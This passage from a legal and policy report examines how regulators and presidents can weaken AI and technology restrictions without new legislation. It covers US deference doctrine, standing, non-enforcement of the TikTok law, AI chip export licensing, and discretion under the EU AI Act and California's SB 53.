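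The government argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a future AI statute, suggesting that Congress could not foresee its gaps and would want experts to fill them. The majority answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without having to accept its interpretation of the law.

### What agencies can still do

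*After Chevron*, a law-firm commentary by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), cautioned against overstating the significance of the decision that ended Chevron deference. Agencies still have a good deal of room to reinterpret statutes.

Courts may still give weight to an agency's reading if they find it persuasive, which lawyers call *Skidmore* weight after a 1944 case. Judges consider how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. They find a reading especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed. An AI regulator's first interpretation of a new act would therefore have an advantage over a revision ten years later, whether the first interpretation was strict or lax.

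Congress can also expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The Supreme Court's examples include a law requiring nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations". Broad words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can leave an agency similar discretion. Judges then decide how far the power extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it, but they do not choose the definition. If an AI act required testing of "high-risk models, as defined by the agency", officials could narrow the definition with much less legal risk than if Congress had left "high-risk models" undefined.

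Judges also still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail an environmental review needs. An AI agency's finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability would probably receive similar treatment. Officials who wanted to weaken a testing law might therefore have more success disputing the evidence than reinterpreting the law's wording. The Justice Department reportedly disputed evidence in this way when it pressed the FDA to withdraw its cancer finding.

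Appeals courts have applied these distinctions both to uphold agency rules and to strike them down. In September 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld a minimum salary that the Department of Labor had set for exempting office workers from overtime pay, because Congress had told the department to define the exempt group. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. Those rules depended on classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service". The commission had changed the classification in 2015, 2017 and 2024, and under *Chevron* the D.C. Circuit had accepted both classifications. The Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is not a telecommunications service, and a later commission cannot easily reverse that.

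The first lawsuits over a new AI law are therefore unusually important. Under *Chevron*, if a court upheld an agency's narrow reading of a statute, the next administration could still adopt a broader one. Now, if a court decides that the narrow reading is best, that may settle the question until Congress or the Supreme Court intervenes.

### Section 20 without deference

Ending deference might not have saved the Glass-Steagall limit. The 1987 applications depended on the Board's narrow reading of "securities", which the Second Circuit accepted after its own study of the act, without fully deferring to the Board. A court following *Loper Bright* could well have accepted that reading too.

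The judges deferred on "engaged principally", but they also gave their own reasons for rejecting the banks' interpretation. The figure of 5% to 10%, however, depended on deference. The Second Circuit said section 20 "implicitly delegates" to the Board the power to decide when a firm is engaged principally in underwriting. Under *Loper Bright*, an undefined term is not enough to delegate such a power, so a court today would have to find other support for the number or draw the line itself.

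That could have helped the banks. In 1946 the D.C. Circuit read "primarily engaged", the similar phrase in section 32, to mean more than 50% of a firm's business, though the Supreme Court later reversed it. Judges who had to find the best reading of section 20 might have allowed, in a single ruling, almost half of a subsidiary's revenue to come from corporate underwriting, whereas the Board took nine years to reach 25%.

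The later increases would have been harder to defend, because under *Skidmore* a change counts against the agency. The Board would have had to explain why a word that allowed 10% in 1989 allowed 25% seven years later. The Board might have persuaded a court with its evidence about fees and interest rates, but the court would not have presumed that the Board was entitled to choose.

The securities firms also lost ground for a reason unrelated to deference. When the Board extended its approvals to corporate stocks and bonds in 1989, their trade association sued again, this time in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that banks could easily manipulate a limit based only on revenue. In *Securities Industries Association v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, Silberman (1990) held for the court that the association could not raise this argument because the Second Circuit had already settled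 the point. The Second Circuit had removed the market-share cap without asking the Board whether the revenue cap was adequate alone, which Silberman admitted was surprising. The Board had originally thought it was not. The association apparently said nothing about this during the first case, and that oversight left the limit permanently weaker.

The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain in force. The 1995 decision that let national banks sell annuities therefore still stands, although it relied partly on deference.

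### Old statutes and new risks

Until Congress passes a broad AI law, an agency that wants to restrict developers has to find the power in an older statute. In October 2023, for example, the Biden administration issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law about industrial supply for national defense, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

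The end of deference makes such moves riskier but does not rule them out. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to some kits for building guns at home. The Court found, without deferring to the agency, that the act's words covered at least some of the kits. An agency that wanted to apply an old product-safety law to an AI system would need a similarly close fit between the law's words and the system.

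The major questions doctrine also constrains agencies. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before deciding a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the EPA's claim that the Clean Air Act let the agency push electricity generation from coal toward gas and renewables. The Court was suspicious partly because the EPA had found a very broad power in a seldom-used part of an old law. A judge would probably be as suspicious if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices to require a license for every frontier model.

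The doctrine can also limit how far agencies loosen rules. Lawyers often treat *MCI v. AT&T* (1994) as an early example. Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission "modify" the requirement that long-distance telephone companies file their prices with the government, and the commission used this power to excuse most of them. The Supreme Court held that "modify" allowed only moderate changes. It thought Congress was unlikely to have let an agency decide whether to regulate an industry's prices at all. If an AI agency had the power to "modify" testing duties and used it to exempt almost every developer, it could lose in court for the same reason.

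The law formally treats tightening and loosening restrictions alike, but judges will probably hear many more challenges to tightening, because companies can establish standing more easily than the public can.

### Who could challenge a lax AI ruling?

To have standing, a plaintiff must also show that the agency's decision caused the injury and that a court can remedy it. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax its conditions on the drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, since they did not prescribe or use the drug and the FDA had not required them to do anything. It also rejected the argument that the doctors must have standing because otherwise perhaps no one could sue.

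Securities firms had no such trouble over Glass-Steagall, because new competition from banks counted as an injury. Banks later used the same kind of injury against credit unions, which are lenders that their customers own. In 1998 they persuaded the Supreme Court that the credit unions' regulator had unlawfully relaxed the limits on who could join one. (Congress changed the law within six months to let the credit unions keep growing.)

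Most AI restrictions have no rival industry of this kind. A duty to test models before release applies to all large developers, and most of them would welcome a lax reading. A developer might sue if the agency exempted only its competitors, for example by excusing companies that publish their models' files. But it could offer to drop the case in return for the same exemption.

Testing laboratories would lose business under a lax ruling, which counts as an injury for the purpose of suing. But a plaintiff's interest must also be at least arguably among those the statute protects. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit held that companies that treated hazardous waste could not sue to make the EPA's rules stricter, because Congress's purpose in passing the law was not to bring them customers. The Supreme Court has since made this test easier to meet, so a laboratory might do better today, especially if the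 act gave laboratories an official role.

Members of the public would have to base their claim on the risk to themselves. The D.C. Circuit accepted such a claim in 2006, when the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert had estimated that the extra ultraviolet light would give skin cancer to two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members. No comparable method exists for estimating how much one untested AI model adds to a particular person's risk. People already harmed by an AI system, such as victims of fraud or cyberattacks, could show an injury more easily, but they would still have to connect it to the agency's ruling.

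### Decisions not to enforce

The Supreme Court made it even harder to challenge an agency that does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, which it had never approved, and the FDA refused. The justices held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce a law. They reasoned that an agency has to decide where to spend limited staff and money, and that it does not coerce anyone when it declines to act. They compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

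Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when the agency must act. "The agency shall investigate every reported incident within 30 days" gives a judge a standard to apply, while "the agency may investigate incidents" does not. The justices also left open whether courts could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties, though plaintiffs have rarely won on that ground.

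A lack of standing can also block a lawsuit. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by two states that wanted the federal government to arrest more immigrants, because a plaintiff usually has no legal interest in whether the government enforces the law against someone else.

Since *Loper Bright*, officials have had a reason not to explain how they read a statute. If an AI agency publishes an interpretation that selling online access to a model is not a "release", a court that hears a challenge will decide what the word means without deferring to the agency. If the agency publishes nothing and never investigates a company that sells access without testing, a court may have nothing to review. The company has less security, since a later administration could bring a case, but it can sell access in the meantime.

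### Commissioners the president can dismiss

Congress used to protect some regulatory agencies from political pressure by putting commissioners with fixed terms in charge. The president could remove FTC commissioners, for instance, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members without claiming any of these grounds. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld it.

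The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court, and the majority counted all of these as executive power. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the dissenters listed other agencies whose protections against dismissal are now in doubt, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure.

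A commission that issued AI licenses or fined developers would almost certainly be in the same position. A new president could replace its members on the first day instead of waiting for their terms to end. The new members could immediately drop investigations and withdraw guidance, and grant exemptions as soon as the act's procedures allowed. Only a new interpretation of the act would have to satisfy a court that did not defer to them. *Slaughter* therefore speeds up the coalitional drift that Horn and Shepsle described, while *Loper Bright* restricts only the drift that depends on reinterpreting the act.

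But agency independence never reliably protected restrictions. The Federal Reserve Board loosened section 20 even though its members had long terms and could not be fired at will. Direct control of agencies also lets a president who favors strict AI rules remove commissioners who are too close to the industry.

Members of the Federal Reserve Board are still protected from removal without cause. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four not to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a Board member, while she challenged her dismissal. The majority held that this protection is constitutional because the Board follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had shielded from presidential control. The government had not disputed the protection's validity, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that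 the question was outside the case.

Congress probably could not use this exception by making the Federal Reserve the AI regulator. As Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) points out, the majority said Congress may not give the Board extra regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies might need a founding-era precedent to qualify for an exception, and AI regulation has no obvious one.

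A body without executive power might still be independent. The Supreme Court noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but it did not define the limits. Congress could try to protect a board's members from removal if the board only tested AI models and published the results, leaving another agency to act on them. The board could not stop a release, but its results could make it easier to see when the law was not being enforced.

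*Slaughter* also did not settle what happens to an agency's powers when it loses its independence. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* notes that the majority left open whether the removal clause can be separated from the rest of the FTC's authority. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have given commissions so much power if it had known the president would control them. He added that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take that power back, since few presidents would agree to lose it.

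The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to limit presidential control, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. These rules could prevent a bare majority from granting exemptions, but also from bringing cases. If a commission cannot act, the effect depends on how Congress wrote the restriction. If developers need a license, new releases stop because an empty commission cannot grant one, but if developers may release models unless the commission objects, a president can in practice lift the restriction by leaving the seats empty.

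## What happens when the government declines to apply a technology restriction?

A president can also stop applying a restriction while the agency responsible for it is fully staffed. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The law was precise and the Supreme Court upheld it, but the government did not enforce it for a year. The statute covering AI chips instead gives the executive broad power to license exports. Officials used that power to tighten, loosen and again tighten the controls on China in 2025 and 2026.

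### A deadline that passed

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. Members feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance, TikTok's owner, hand over Americans' data or change what they saw in the app. Unless ByteDance sold TikTok, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating it in the United States after January 19, 2025, and barred hosting companies from keeping it running there. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user who had access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion.

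The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. He first had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, that the parties had made significant progress and that binding agreements were in place.

Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the act in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), and no justice dissented. The Court held that even if the act burdened free speech, Congress had good reason to stop a foreign adversary from collecting data on so many Americans.

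TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of January 18, 2025. It came back the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to protect the companies that served it. On January 20 he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act for 75 days. No buyer had signed a binding agreement, and Trump did not make the certification required for an extension. He issued four more orders, the last of which delayed enforcement until January 23, 2026.

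Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks. An order not to enforce a law does not make a violation legal, and Senator Tom Cotton had warned that companies could face "ruinous liability", including from shareholders and state attorneys general. The two companies restored the app in February, after the Justice Department sent them written assurances. In later letters to Apple, Google, Amazon, Oracle and others, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for the period the orders covered. The department did not release the letters until July 2025, in response to Freedom of Information Act requests.

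### The case for waiting, and why no court stepped in

In his first order, Trump objected that the deadline fell one day before his inauguration, which left him no time to review the intelligence or negotiate. He wanted a solution that protected national security without abruptly shutting down a platform that millions of people used. Bondi claimed more broadly in her letters that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the act should be read so as not to infringe on those powers.

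The practical argument has some force, because a sale needed China's consent and a shutdown might have destroyed much of what a buyer would pay for. But Congress had considered the need for more time and allowed 90 more days under strict conditions. Bondi's legal argument is weaker, because if a president's foreign affairs powers could override a deadline this specific, they could override almost any restriction involving a foreign country. Critics compared the orders to the power to suspend laws, which the English Parliament took from the king in 1689. Prosecutors often decline to bring cases, but they rarely tell companies in advance that they may break a law.

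Nobody obtained a court order to enforce the deadline. The act gave enforcement to the attorney general alone, and courts seldom review a decision not to enforce. The act said the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations, which might have persuaded a court to hear a case, but a plaintiff would also have needed standing. The companies that the act restricted welcomed the orders, and individual members of Congress usually cannot sue because the executive ignores a law they voted for.

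TikTok's competitors were the most plausible plaintiffs. Meta, which owns Instagram, might have claimed lost business, as securities firms did when regulators let banks into their market. Google competes with TikTok through YouTube, but it was also relying on Bondi's letters to carry TikTok in its app store. Both companies had many other matters before the administration, which may have discouraged them from suing.

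The sale closed on January 22, 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of a new American joint venture, just under the 20% at which the act treats an app as under foreign control. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15%. The act also required a sale to end any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The venture planned to retrain an algorithm licensed from ByteDance, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had expressed concern about such an arrangement. But the act let the president decide whether a sale qualified, and Trump had decided in September 2025 that this one did.

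The law still had an effect. ByteDance gave up majority control of an app that it had said it would not sell, and it would have had little reason to negotiate without the threat of a ban. But the government suspended the deadline, and the sale closed 368 days after the original date.

### A license to export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the secretary of commerce to create a procedure for licensing exports of controlled items (U.S. Code, 2023), but it does not ban selling AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which items need a license and who gets one. The act's stated policy is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military strength, but only as far as necessary and after considering the effect on the American economy. An official can cite this policy to refuse a chip sale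 or to approve one.

| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls | Tighter |
| August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 in return for a share of revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS stops presuming that it will refuse licenses for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
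| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips in data centers abroad | Tighter |

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Few H20s reached China under the arrangement, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

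The payment was legally questionable. The statute, as published on the government archive govinfo, provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The government could argue that the companies had volunteered to pay, or that it was charging for sales rather than applications. The first argument is hard to accept if companies had to agree to pay to get a license. But only Nvidia and AMD had an obvious right to sue, and they had gained access to a large market. As with TikTok, the text was clear and the companies it covered had no reason to ask a court to apply it.

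### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 and AMD sell the MI325X in China in exchange for a 25% cut for the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. BIS carried out the decision in January through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The revision replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 that were already on sale in the United States.

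Under the rule, exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The testing requirement also let the government collect the 25%. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they had to enter the United States for testing before going on to China. The government could charge an import tariff when they arrived, which is not, on its face, a license fee or a tax on exports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds alongside the rule.

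The government argued for the change on the grounds that controls should keep up with technology. In a BIS statement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagreed. At a hearing covered in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), he said that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely.

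Both sides were arguing about policy, and a court would have had little to add. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so BIS did not have to invite comments before it changed the rule. The exemption also removes the usual route for challenging an agency in court. The end of judicial deference to agencies rests on the APA too, so even that change may do little to restrain BIS.

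### What the licensing records contained

Export licenses are normally confidential, like the Comptroller's 2000 decision to let banks buy shares. But the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees when they ask for it. The Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks pointed this out when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded licensing information. The act also lets a committee publish the information if it decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

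Mast used this power on November 19, 2026, to release AI chip license records covering December 2025 to May 11, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Nvidia and AMD had described the risk of diversion to forbidden users as low in every application, according to the committee's statement in RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026).

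Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, he called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That figure is right for the list as it stood in November: Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. But RedState reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the records cover. Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025, accounted for about 17% of the chips. The Commerce Department replied that it was following the January rule, which had added significant security requirements.

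China also obtained far fewer chips than BIS approved. None had shipped by May 11. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia later stopped them. If Nvidia had wanted to continue, however, the licenses would have let it send China several hundred thousand chips that BIS would almost certainly have refused to license a year earlier.

### Tightening by the same method

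Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent them in other countries' data centers. On November 15, 2026, BIS released an interim rule restricting this practice, and the rule took effect four days later. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of computing power. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit.

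BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule without that bill. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

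BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal under a 2023 rule, which barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the rule did not expressly cover renting, and that companies had built data centers in Southeast Asia assuming that renting was legal. If BIS is right, those companies had been breaking the law for three years without any official objecting. This reinterpretation is as bold as some of those that helped the banks, although it makes a restriction stricter.

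The interim rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to control chip exports to most of the world. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and never enforced it, so the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months with no effect.

Companies reacted quickly to the new controls. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A data center operator that loses such a contract has a clear injury, whereas nobody had a comparable one when BIS loosened the H200 controls. The operator might well sue, though it would face the same limits on judicial review.

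### Congress tries to fix the limit in law

Some members of Congress wanted to remove part of this discretion. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* records that negotiators left it out of the final text.

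Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that December. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill's first version to the law on arms sales, because it would have required the government to notify Congress before allowing any chip at least as capable as the H20 to be sold to an adversary. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post, quoted by ArcaMax, which objected that the bill would limit the president's control over chip exports and weaken his position against China. Nvidia and AMD argued that broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

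The Senate added a version to its defense bill in July 2026. Support grew in November, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. The publicity probably helped, since Nvidia had defeated a milder measure a year earlier in negotiations that few voters followed. The White House suggested changes to the chip bills but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

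By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the final defense bill, along with separate bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text was due within days and that both chambers still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

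Accounts of the ban differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that would permanently forbid selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Eastland, writing a few days later, says the ban would block chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so the ban she describes would not by itself reverse the January rule.

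Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want China to have Blackwell chips, so for now the ban would mostly put his own policy into law. It would matter if he or a later president changed course, because BIS could no longer allow the sales by rewriting its review policy. The president could still decline to enforce the ban, as Trump did with TikTok, but exporters who relied on that would take a greater risk than Apple and Google did. Those companies only had to keep distributing an app that Americans already used, while Nvidia would have to start shipping chips that Congress had just forbidden it to sell, and breaking export law can be a crime. If the ban lasts only 18 months, however, Nvidia could wait for it to expire, and BIS might be free to license Blackwell sales by the middle of 2028.

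## Which parts of today's AI laws can be loosened without amending them?

The United States has no general federal law on AI developers, so the main restrictions come from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. These laws forbid very little and mostly require developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, publish summaries of their tests, and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. When regulators weakened Glass-Steagall, banks entered a business that had been closed to them. Weakening an AI law might produce no such visible change, because developers would still file every document, but their plans would be vaguer and their auditors more lenient.

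The legislatures also gave officials different amounts of discretion. The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, but no official in California or New York can change the threshold in their state's law.

### The European threshold

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Among general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, it regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. Their providers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this group.

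The Commission, the EU's executive, can change this number by delegated act, a regulation that the legislators authorized in advance. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they produce the same abilities from less compute. But if the law is meant only for the leading companies, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, since many more companies can then reach 10^25.

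The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing "to single out the most advanced models". On that reading, a model could leave the group because better models had appeared, even though it was as dangerous as before. The document also mentions adding further thresholds, so the Commission has not committed to raising the existing one.

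The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to veto a delegated act and can extend that by three more. But a veto takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a large majority of governments, so a looser threshold would take effect unless its opponents won one of those votes in time. Blocking a change this way is still easier than in the United States, where opponents of an agency's interpretation usually need a new statute.

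Opponents in Europe also have better access to the courts. Any member state, the Parliament or the Council can ask the EU's judges to annul a delegated act without showing that it harmed them. Companies and campaign groups have to show that the act affects them directly, and often individually, which members of the public rarely can. But EU judges usually overturn the Commission's technical judgments only for clear errors, so a well-documented increase to 10^26 would probably survive.

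A government can also sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. A similar case over the AI threshold would be harder to win because Article 51 sets no deadline.

### Exceptions for single models

A developer can avoid the systemic-risk duties even if the threshold stays at 10^25. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a developer must notify the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the argument must rest on the model's capabilities.

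This is case-by-case approval of the kind that let American banks into derivatives. Suppose the Commission accepts that a model trained only for chemistry poses no systemic risk. The next applicant has a chemistry model that also writes code, and a later one has a coding model that can do some chemistry. After a few such approvals, an exemption meant to apply "exceptionally" might cover many models. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders could notice a missing model, but they might never see the argument for exempting it. A developer could sue if the Commission rejected its argument. If the Commission accepted a weak argument, the most likely plaintiff would be a member state, and governments seldom sue over one company's product.

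The Commission can also tighten the law for individual models. It can designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the copy of Article 51 published by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. The criteria include how many people use the model and what tools it can operate. The Commission can therefore cover a capable model trained on little compute, which officials in California and New York cannot do.

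### Guidelines, the code of practice and Article 6(3)

The duties for general-purpose models fall on their "provider", but the act does not define how much a company must change someone else's model before it becomes the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes a provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could use 1.5 × 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider, although that amount alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The original developer's duties still apply to the model it released, but not to the altered version.

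The Commission could change the fraction from a third to a half by publishing new guidelines, without a vote in any parliament. Because guidelines are not binding, courts will not normally annul them. Judges could reject the fraction if a case reached them, but only the Commission enforces these duties, so a company that follows its guidelines runs little legal risk.

Developers can also shape the code of practice. Independent experts wrote it, the Commission endorsed it in August 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. Under its safety chapter, each company writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept and why. The AI Office can object to a weak framework, but if it never does, the code could become much less demanding without any change to its text. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the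 first year, before its power to fine them began in August 2026.

A separate part of the act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. Article 6(3) exempts a system from that category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for a person's own assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself and records it in writing. A program that checks whether job applications include a required certificate would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants would not. Any system that builds profiles of people always counts as high-risk.

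"Narrow" leaves as much room for argument as "principally" did in section 20. The Commission can add or change exceptions by delegated act, but Article 6 does not allow these changes to reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Judges would find this anti-backsliding clause much harder to apply than the American one for appliances, because "overall" protection is not measured by a number. The clause applies only to delegated acts, so it would not stop the Commission from recommending a generous reading of "narrow procedural task" in guidelines.

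### The Omnibus

The largest change to the AI Act so far was an amendment. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026. The amendment delayed most duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and policing from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery were delayed by a year, to August 2028.

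The Commission asked for more discretion than it received. Under its November 2025 proposal, the duties would have started after it decided that technical standards and other support were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the governments wrote fixed dates into the law instead, so postponing the duties again will require another public vote.

The amendment also tightened the law. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that it expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. This mix of looser and tighter rules resembles Congress's 1996 bargain over pesticides. Still, the open vote gave companies a large concession,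 16 months without the main duties for hiring and credit systems. That is probably worth more to them than anything the Commission has yet given in guidelines.

### Fixed numbers in California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, shows that the state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which must pass a new law to make them.

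This protects the numbers from officials, but better algorithms will still weaken the compute threshold. Inflation strengthens the revenue test, because a fixed $500 million covers slightly smaller companies each year. Even so, a company that raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing last year would fail the revenue test and escape the main duties, however powerful its model.

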